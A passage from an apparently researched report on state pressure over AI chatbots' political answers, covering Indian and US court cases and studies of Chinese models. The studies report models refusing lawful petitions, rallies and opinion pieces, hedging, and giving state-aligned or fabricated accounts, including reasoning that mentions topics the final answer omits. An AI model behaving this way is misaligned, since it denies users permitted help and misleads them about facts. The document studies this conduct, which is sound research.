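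In the third case, the comedian Kunal Kamra, whose work includes political satire, challenged a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules in the Bombay High Court. The amendment allowed the central government's own fact-checking unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" online information about the government's business. A platform that kept such material up would risk losing its protection under section 79. Two judges disagreed in January 2024, and a third sided with Kamra that September, so the court struck the rule down. The majority found the key terms vague and observed that falsehood alone is not among the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2). The rule would also have made the government the judge of claims about itself.

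The objections to the fact-checking unit would all apply if an Indian ministry required chatbots to correct "misleading" statements about government policy. Vietnam's decree on information that is "only partly true" gives officials much the same power that the Bombay court rejected.

On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed a petition by the social network X against Sahyog, an online portal run by India's Home Ministry through which officials send platforms removal notices under section 79. X had argued that the government could order blocking only under section 69A, which has safeguards. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the government defended the portal as a tool that helps officials and platforms act against unlawful content. The judge read *Shreya Singhal*'s limits on section 79 as applying to an older set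 of rules.

Two parts of his judgment matter a good deal for AI companies. South First reports his view that X could not rely on Article 19 because only Indian citizens can. On that view, OpenAI or Google could not bring a free speech claim in its own name, and an Indian user would have to do so. He also rejected X's reliance on American law. According to Storyboard18, he wrote that American thinking "cannot be transplanted" into Indian constitutional law, because the Indian right to free speech has express restrictions. *Shreya Singhal* drew on American cases, though it noted the differences.

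In a statement quoted in The Wire's *X to Appeal Karnataka HC Order* (2025), X replied that incorporation abroad should not stop it from raising these concerns, since its users' voices are central to the platform. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the 351-page judgment of paying "lip service" to the constitution's limits on censorship. The volume of government requests lends the critics some support. X told the appeal court that it had received 29,118 in the first half of 2025, or about 160 a day, far more than anyone could consider seriously.

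Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted four cases, including X's appeal and a separate petition by Kamra, while it considers the government's request to transfer them to the Supreme Court. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the Bombay High Court then adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely on 11 September.

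India's Supreme Court paused the lawsuits and left the Sahyog portal running. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes officials using section 79 to make Meta and X remove posts, with little transparency or legal recourse for the people who wrote them. In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

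### The three requests in India

Under *Shreya Singhal*, an explanation of a separatist movement's case is discussion, which Article 19 protects. Section 152 makes that protection less certain because a sympathetic explanation might "encourage feelings", but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody did so purposely or knowingly. A provider whose model answers millions of questions about politics has a good defence, and a stronger one than a user who publishes the explanation with an enthusiastic introduction.

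The petition is harder to classify under Indian law than under the international standards. It is advocacy, which *Shreya Singhal* also protects, but Parliament amended Article 19(2) with campaigns for secession in mind, and the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967 defines "unlawful activity" to include supporting a claim for secession, even without violence. *Balwant Singh* is an awkward precedent because the two men won partly on the ground that nobody had responded to them, whereas a petition is meant to get a response. An organiser with 50,000 signatures would have to persuade a court that *Balwant Singh* also protects separatists who attract public support.

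The call for an armed attack is incitement, and India may punish it. Officials could also order a platform to block it once someone posted it.

Even a good defence takes time to establish. The special court convicted Balwant Singh and his colleague on 2 March 1985, and the Supreme Court acquitted them on 1 March 1995. A provider's lawyers may therefore advise the company to have its model deflect, even if they accept that an Indian court would probably protect the petition.

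### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

Gemini caused a political argument in the United States in the same month as its answer about Modi, because its image generator had drawn historical figures such as the American Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", cites this, without naming the company, as an example of what it is meant to prevent.

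The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may also have to pay for removing its system.

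Most people would want a government chatbot to be truthful, but it is harder to decide what counts as neutral, because the order's examples of ideological dogma all come from one side of American politics. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion", including ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behaviour, and a truthful model would describe that disagreement. A vendor may worry that the agency will see even a careful account as dogma.

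On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put both principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of the system prompt, filters or tests for bias. The order itself discourages them from demanding the model's weights.

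The order's requirements are much lighter than China's assessment. There is no official question bank or pass mark, and a vendor can largely comply by disclosing what it did. If an agency asks its model to explain the separatist movement's case, the contract requires truth and neutrality, and nothing in the order requires the model to leave out the argument for independence. But these terms are vague enough that an official who dislikes an answer can call it biased.

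American law gives the government considerable freedom as a buyer, so it may choose a model that gives blunt answers for its own staff, just as it may choose the wording of its own leaflets. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding conditions to control what organisations say outside the programme it pays for. A vendor that complies through a system prompt can keep its federal service separate from its public one. If it instead retrains the model and sells that version to everyone, the federal purchasing condition also changes the answers private customers get. A company would still have to show that the government had required this, and that the company had not simply chosen to maintain one model because it was cheaper than maintaining two.

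### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would extend the demand for neutrality beyond government contracts. The agency is concerned that companies secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Its theory is that a company deceives customers who reasonably expect a straight answer if its model instead gives them an answer that serves the company's hidden ideology.

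A policy statement explains how the Commission intends to use its existing powers and does not create a new offence. To win a deception case, the Commission normally has to show that a company's claim or silence was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. This is fairly simple if a company advertises its model as politically neutral but has secretly trained it to favour one party. It is much harder if the company promised nothing, because the Commission then has to say what people expect of a chatbot when they ask about abortion or immigration. Calvert considers the Commission's idea of consumers' expectations "amorphous" and its whole premise speculative, and he notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical.

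The theory's one attractive use is that it could apply to a company that sells Americans a model secretly trained to reframe its answers in a foreign state's favour. Requiring the company to disclose such training would help users without dictating the model's answers. But the Commission would need to decide which answers are distorted, and the commissioners are political appointees. A later majority could use the same theory against a model that goes too far in complying with the 2025 order.

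### *Moody* and *Vullo*

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main obstacle to imposing neutrality on the public at large. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing posts based on viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. Both states thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan treated the platforms' choices as expression and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

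If a chatbot's trained responses count as the provider's expression, an order to make them neutral has the same flaw as the Texas law. The court did not finally strike down either law, which weakens the comparison. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Barrett's doubts about choices left to AI, and the unsettled ruling in *Garcia*, also leave it open whether a model's answers are anyone's speech. The case for protection is strongest where people at the company wrote down how the model should handle politics and then trained it to do so.

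*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerns pressure that officials apply in private. Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had urged insurers to reconsider their links with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. The group alleged that she also privately told one insurer she would go easier on unrelated violations if it cut its ties. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten to use their powers to suppress it. To decide whether an official made such a threat, courts consider the official's authority and wording, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

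*Vullo* applies most directly to informal demands, such as the Missouri attorney general's threat to AI companies. Complaining about a chatbot's answer is ordinary political speech, but an official who asks for a different answer while mentioning their power to open an investigation comes close to doing what Vullo allegedly did. Chandrasekhar's statement about Gemini, which named the laws he thought Google had broken, would raise the same issue if an American official had made it.

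A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still receive no compensation. After the case returned to the appeals court, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, cited security in demanding that Anthropic allow more uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the department was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

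Each side had a serious argument. The department held that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier could not veto a mission. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. It also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data, much of it commercially available, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company could therefore have good reason to refuse a lawful use.

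Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they could not do without it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department applied the label, which Congress had created mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

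Anthropic sued in two courts because two statutes were involved. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's instruction and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it, which would be illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. As of April 2026, civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the department could still exclude it from defence contracts. Both rulings were provisional, and the Washington court had set a hearing for May.

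The dispute was about what a model may be used for and barely touched on political answers. It is still relevant to them because the government used its power as a buyer to punish a supplier. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and courts would not normally object. Lin objected because the measures went much further than ending a contract. A court would probably allow an agency to cancel a purchase over a biased answer, but probably not to try to drive the vendor out of business over it.

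### Who can strike a demand down

| Demand | What it requires | Who can strike it down | Main difficulty for a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: section 69A order | Block specified information or a whole service | High Courts and the Supreme Court | Orders are confidential |
| India: notice through Sahyog | Remove specified material or risk liability | The same courts; the main cases are on hold | Foreign companies may be unable to rely on Article 19 |
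| India: section 152 | No purposeful or knowing encouragement of separatism | The same courts, including through a prosecuted person's defence | A case can take years |
| US: 2025 order on AI purchases | Truthful and neutral models for federal agencies | Federal courts | The government has wide freedom as a buyer |
| US: FTC proposal | No hidden ideological distortion | Federal courts, once the Commission acts against a company | A proposal alone may give nobody grounds to sue |
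| US: Defense Department's terms | Any lawful military use | Federal courts | Judges defer to the military on security |

India's constitution names sovereignty as a ground for restricting speech, so Indian courts mostly consider how close the speech came to causing harm and whether officials followed the right procedure. The US Constitution lists no such grounds. American courts are more suspicious of any government attempt to correct the balance of private speech, but they are more reluctant to intervene when the government is spending its own money or running its armed forces. An American provider is therefore in a strong legal position if the state orders its public chatbot to stop explaining separatism, and in a much weaker one if a federal agency declines to buy the chatbot.

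In both countries, the company usually has to bring the case. The user who wanted help with the petition also has a free speech interest, and in India she may be the only one who can rely on Article 19. But she will rarely know that an official had anything to do with the reply, and the company, which does know, may prefer to change the model rather than go to court. Google could have asked an Indian court whether the ministry had any power over Gemini's answers, but it restricted election questions instead, so no judge had to decide the issue.

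## What Chinese-developed models do with political requests

Companies rarely say whether a government influenced a chatbot's answer, so researchers have to infer it from the answers. The most careful attempt is the September 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who kept each request the same and changed only the place. Kimi helped with a petition in Canada but not in China.

### The same request in different places

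Liu and colleagues tested ten models. Four came from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small models with published weights, and their results were reported separately.

The user in each request was "an ordinary citizen" with a view on one of 18 policies, such as a minimum wage, voter identification, campus speech or protest zones. In half the requests, the citizen wanted to organise other people through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. In the other half, the citizen wanted help with a solitary task, such as writing an opinion article. Half the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each version appeared in three settings: two Chinese cities (such as Zhengzhou and Qingdao),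 two cities in a foreign democracy (such as Lisbon and Porto) and two fictional towns (such as Ashland and Westbrook). Each model therefore received 216 political requests, all about lawful, nonviolent activity.

Kimi responded to the request about the petition in Chinese cities by saying that citizens may express their opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointing to official channels. The coders counted this as an explicit refusal because it gave the user no help.

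Kimi's behaviour was typical of the four Chinese models, which together refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about fictional towns. Because the last two rates are close, the researchers rule out a general tendency to refuse requests that name real places.

| Model | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Gap (points) | Effect of organising others (points) |
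|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 | +19 |
| All four | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62 | +27 |

The four models did not help with 24% of the requests about foreign democracies, and Doubao accounts for much of that figure. The other three helped with almost nine in ten of these requests, so they can plan a strike or draft a petition.

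Part of the gap may come from models holding back to protect the user, since organising a march is far riskier in Zhengzhou than in Lisbon, even though the requests were worded identically. The American models, which refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about foreign democracies, may have done something like this. But user safety is a poor explanation for the Chinese models' refusals to help someone write an article supporting the government.

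### Organising others and expressing an opinion

Liu and colleagues' experiment builds on a 2013 study of Chinese social media by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together. Criticism gives rulers useful information about corrupt officials and failing policies, while coordination is more dangerous to a regime because it shows people that others share their grievances and will act on them. Liu and colleagues use the term "collective-action potential" for the degree to which a request helps people organise.

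On average, the four Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of solitary tasks, a difference of 27 points. Whether a request opposed the government made less difference, adding about 15 points to the refusal rate.

| Position of the user | Refusals, solitary task | Refusals, organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

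The models were therefore more likely to refuse a citizen who wanted to hold a rally in favour of the government than one who wanted to write an article against it. This is hard to explain if the models are only protecting the government from criticism.

The researchers also asked for help with non-political events, such as a book drive for a public library. Organising others raised refusals by only 8 points for these events, so the models do not seem to object much to gathering people. The effect was about 19 points larger for political events, but this difference is uncertain because it is statistically significant if the calculation treats topics as the independent units (p = 0.037) but not if it treats the four models that way (p = 0.26). The effect of organising on political requests also varied widely between companies around the 27-point average. DeepSeek refused solitary tasks slightly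 more often than organising, so for that model the subject of China appears to matter and the type of activity does not.

The models also refused 42% of critical requests that did not involve organising anyone. That figure pools all three settings, and the published totals imply a much higher rate for China. The four models refused 248 of the 288 requests set there. Even if those refusals included all 144 requests to organise, the models must also have refused at least 104 of the 144 solitary tasks. At most 51 of these refusals can have been for supportive tasks, because the models refused only 51 supportive solitary tasks across all three settings. They must therefore have refused at least 53 of the 72 critical solitary tasks, or 74%. Similarly, even if they refused all 72 critical tasks, they must have refused at least 32 of the 72 solitary tasks that supported the Chinese government, or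 44%.

To test whether the Chinese models could tell an opinion article from a call to mobilise, Liu and colleagues showed them the same requests, in Chinese, and asked them to classify each one's collective-action potential without carrying it out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified solitary political tasks as not mobilisation 95.2% of the time, and almost never missed real mobilisation. The models can evidently make the distinction that King and his co-authors found in human censorship, but their refusals do not follow it closely.

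Doubao refused even to do the classification in 62 cases, 61 of which concerned political organising in China. It did classify cases about a library book drive in the same cities.

A provider has reason to refuse more requests than the censors would. It risks punishment for a forbidden answer and gains little from a permitted one, as the Vietnamese fines illustrated, and it has no use for the information that rulers get from public complaints. Liu and colleagues consider this one possible explanation, but they could not separate it from two others. Safety training on dangerous requests may have made the models more likely to refuse anything similar, or their training data may have taught them to refuse requests about Chinese politics.

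### The same experiment in Chinese

Those results come from requests written in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, organising others had almost the same effect, at about 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to 18.

This is partly because the models refused less openly. About 23% of their political answers in Chinese gave hedged or partial help, compared with 2% in English. The researchers call these answers deflections. They are milder than Kimi's reply about official channels, which counts as a refusal. A user who asks for a petition plan might get general remarks on public participation, a list of warnings and one or two usable steps.

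If an auditor counts these partial answers as failures to help, the gap between China and foreign democracies rises to 32 points, because the models gave them more often to requests about China. That is still only about half the gap in English. When the user writes in Chinese, the models are either more willing to help with Chinese politics or more cautious about every country. The gap alone doesn't show which, and the coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary.

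### Chinese and American models compared

The overall comparison of Chinese and American models is the experiment's weakest result. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues used 58 political requests that most people would want a model to refuse, such as help with manipulating an election or suppressing an opposition. They matched these with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as computer intrusion.

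| Models | Refusals, harmful political requests | Refusals, other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100% |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% |

The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests. This result is not statistically significant, because about a quarter of the 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese" produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears without the two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, because GPT-5.5 and Claude refused harmful political requests about as often as the Chinese models did. A high refusal rate on this test may reflect well on a model, since complying with the requests would mostly help an authoritarian government.

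The comparison between places is much stronger evidence, because each model is its own control. If a model refuses to help with a petition in Wuhan but helps with the same one in Marseille, general caution cannot be the reason. The design cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the difference. It also cannot show whether the restriction is in the model's weights or the provider's filters, because the coders counted a block by a filter as a refusal.

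Two AI systems did most of the coding, but people who checked 480 answers agreed with them closely and found a similar gap (77.3% against 21.6%). Rewording also got past many refusals, so they hinder casual users more than determined ones.

### An earlier baseline

Pan and Xu asked simpler questions in their earlier study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The others were versions of Llama and GPT. They took their topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each question up to 100 times.

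When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Error rates distinguished Chinese models from others less consistently. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, meaning they lacked the key facts, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was around 8%, within the range for models from outside China. Pan and Xu identify three kinds of error. Some answers disputed the question, as when a model said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others avoided the point. One account of internet censorship, for example, omitted the Great Firewall and praised lawful management of the internet. The rest were fabrications, as when a model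 described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

That last answer may have come from ignorance, perhaps because censors had already removed Liu from the Chinese text on which the model was trained. The effect on a student who had never heard of him is much the same either way. Pan and Xu point out that someone who already knows the answer is better able to notice a problem. People who ask sensitive questions to test a model usually know the answer already.

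The refusals extended beyond requests about dissidents. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu tried to separate censorship from ordinary differences between models. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, including some about regulations and historical events, which is evidence against a general lack of skill or data as the cause. Switching from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so the language of the training data is probably not the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the idea that regulation increases refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model,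 and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

### What the reasoning includes and the answer omits

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users can read these steps, so researchers can look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this by asking R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics that, according to the archive of China Digital Times, Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere.

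Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic's key terms but its answer contained none of them. For example, R1 might reason about a particular protest and then offer help with something else. This happened more often with specific events than with general themes, and most often with legal institutions, politics and history. It did not happen with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the Nobel Prize in Physics.

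Matching words is a crude way to detect an omission, because an answer can discuss a scandal without naming it, or name it while leaving out everything important. The comparison questions also dropped the words "in China", so they differed from the others in more than sensitivity. But requiring that an answer lack every key term is a fairly demanding criterion, and the examples that Qiu and colleagues reproduce are plainly off the subject.

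The researchers' next step is less convincing. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given, and compared the vocabulary. R1's real answers contained fewer words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "participation", and more such as "innovation" and "enhance". Words like these last two are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but also in company brochures. The most frequent missing words also included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which look like R1's planning notes and may have been copied by the second model.

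Even the stronger result does not show that R1 deliberately withheld information. A filter or a separate stage of training might have changed the answer. The reasoning can also follow the official line. In the Taiwan benchmark described below, R1's reasoning included a reminder to convey the "core position of the One China principle". An auditor who reads only the reasoning would miss restrictions that operate earlier.

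### From refusal to an official account

Reframing is harder to measure than refusal because someone has to decide what a fair answer should say. Yang and colleagues, who reported the "Tank Man" example in August 2026, measured both in nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and religion, and recorded the facts that a faithful answer to each should convey. Other tests used altered images, or only the name of a person or event. An AI judge assessed 21,708 answers for refusal and, separately, for whether they advanced the Chinese government's account.

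The judge found state-aligned framing in 10.9% of the answers and refusal in 4.1%. Some models described a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre, or the flag of the Republic of China as that of "Taiwan Province". State-aligned framing appeared in about 6% of answers when the questions were in English and 16% when they were in Chinese. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two from outside China.

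The change over time is more worrying. The table follows four successive image-reading models in Alibaba's Qwen series.

| Model | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

A third of Qwen3.5-9B's answers took the official line, compared with about one in twenty of Qwen2-VL-7B's, although the newer model looks more open when only refusals are counted.

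Several things besides political training could have contributed to this. Later models may recognise more of the people and places in the images, and a model cannot reframe an event it has not identified. Their answers were also about four times as long, so an official phrase had more chances to appear, and the judge could mark an answer as state-aligned even if it also contained accurate facts. The models differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture. With only four generations, the upward trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.083). All nine models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, so the rates may not apply to the large models behind the main Chinese apps.

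The difference between Chinese and other models is similarly uncertain. The main AI judge found state-aligned framing in 12.9% of answers from Chinese models and 4.0% of answers from the others, a ratio of more than three to one. A second AI judge and the human raters found a ratio of about 1.6, and the difference was not statistically significant. The three human experts often disagreed about framing. Both AI judges missed more than half the cases that most of the humans identified, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

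Software that simply searches for typical refusal phrases is far worse at this. It found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the state-aligned answers. Pan and Xu used a similar search for words such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short replies. It suited their purpose, and they measured errors separately, but an audit that relied on it alone would find relatively few problems with Qwen3.5-9B.

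### Taiwan's sovereignty as a test

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* covers only Taiwan, a subject on which Beijing's position is explicit. In February 2026, Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese legislator who also teaches at National Taiwan University, asked 17 models ten questions in both traditional Chinese and English. The questions included "Is Taiwan a country?" and a request for information about Taiwan's independence movement.

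All six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English, and Qwen's service returned an error for some questions, including the date of Taiwan's National Day. MiniMax M2 scored highest of the six, with five in Chinese and six in English. Kimi K2.5 scored two in Chinese and one in English.

To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and it failed automatically if it contained phrases such as "One China principle". A balanced account that set out both governments' claims in their own words could therefore fail, so these scores do not measure neutrality. Only two of the 17 models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini, passed every question in both languages, while Mistral Large 3, a French model, scored four and three. Ko, who has a political stake in the result, did the scoring himself,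 with a second reviewer for unclear cases. The test is good at detecting explicit agreement with Beijing, as when Qwen called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", but it assesses anything subtler poorly.

Ko also found that DeepSeek Chat did worse in English, with one correct answer compared with five in Chinese. He suggests that its developer may have tuned it to spread Beijing's account to foreigners, though he calls this speculative. The evidence is thin because the difference is only four questions. The test he used gives p = 0.046, but an exact calculation, which is more suitable for so few questions, gives 0.125. MiniMax did slightly better in English than in Chinese. The Chinese questions also used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but generally not used in mainland China, and this may have affected the results.

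### What the US government has measured

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department, reported that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. In absolute terms, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

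In an evaluation published in December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These figures cannot be compared with those from September because CAISI had since expanded its questions.

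CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But Yang and colleagues, like CAISI, found more official framing in Chinese.

More recent evaluations omit the subject. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards against misuse, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship and asked whether it would test future Chinese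 models for them. As of August, the US government had therefore published no such results for the newest Kimi and DeepSeek models.

### How far the conduct goes beyond the clause

This research does not prove that Article 4 of the Interim Measures caused the behaviour. If Article 4 did cause it, the practical effect is that models tend to refuse to help people organise in China, hedge on political opinion there, and give the official account when they do answer. Some of this goes beyond the article's text.

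A cautious lawyer could argue that a strike falls under Article 4's ban on undermining "social stability", but it would be hard to argue the same of a peaceful rally in favour of the government's pension plan. Article 17 of the Interim Measures uses the term "social mobilization", but only to determine which services need a security assessment. The Measures do not forbid services from helping with social mobilization, although the models behave as if they did.

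The refusals to help with opinion articles are even harder to derive from the text. A critic who weighs official statistics on the minimum wage and answers opposing arguments, as the experiment's prompts requested, is not inciting anybody. The models also turned away people who wanted to praise the policy, which cannot be explained by the harm to the nation's image that an official might cite. Nothing in Article 4 protects the governments of Portugal or Canada, yet Doubao refused most requests about foreign democracies. These refusals are also hard to reconcile with the national standard, under which a model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions it should answer, although the provider chooses those questions.

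Reframing also departs from the text, but in a different way. A model that calls a detention facility a training centre avoids harming the nation's image, but Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures to make their output accurate and reliable. Providers appear to take the political duty more seriously than the duty of accuracy. That would be sensible for a company that expects officials to test for political compliance and expects inaccuracy to lead, at most, to complaints from users.

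The evidence on the three requests about a separatist movement is uneven. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 both failed the question about Taiwan's independence movement, which is close to the request for an explanation. The petition for a referendum would probably do worse than the petitions in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which concerned less sensitive matters than secession. None of these studies tested a call for an armed attack, but the four Chinese models would very likely refuse it, since they refused every non-political harmful request in the matched comparison. A provider that refuses all three requests abandons the distinction between advocacy and incitement to violence, on which human rights law depends.

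An audit that counts refusals will detect refusals to write a call to attack and perhaps a petition. It is much more likely to miss omissions in an explanation of a movement, because a model can answer at length and leave out the movement's case. DeepSeek-R1 left the subject out of its answers about six times as often as its service blocked the question or returned a blank. An auditor who works in English will see the Chinese models' open refusals but few of the partial answers that Chinese speakers receive. To detect partial answers, the auditor needs a list of facts that each answer should contain, matched requests about other countries, and someone who can judge what the answer left out.

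## How one country's speech rules reach users in another

In March 2026, a tester with an Australian internet address asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand. The model declined to write anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Thailand enforces such laws, but criticising a foreign king is legal in Australia.

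The request was part of a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), uses the term "censorship by proxy" for models extending one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere. The Board does not claim that any government ordered these refusals, although "censorship" normally implies a censor.

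### Ten models and ten countries

The Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them about five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each country it picked four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution such as China's Communist Party, and the government in general.

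Two prompts were requests for political criticism. One mentioned a protest in the country and was for a flyer critiquing the target, and the other was for a satirical limerick. Five more were requests for yes-or-no opinions, or for writing that justified or joked about violence. The Board gave every prompt to every model five times, in English, and collected 13,524 answers.

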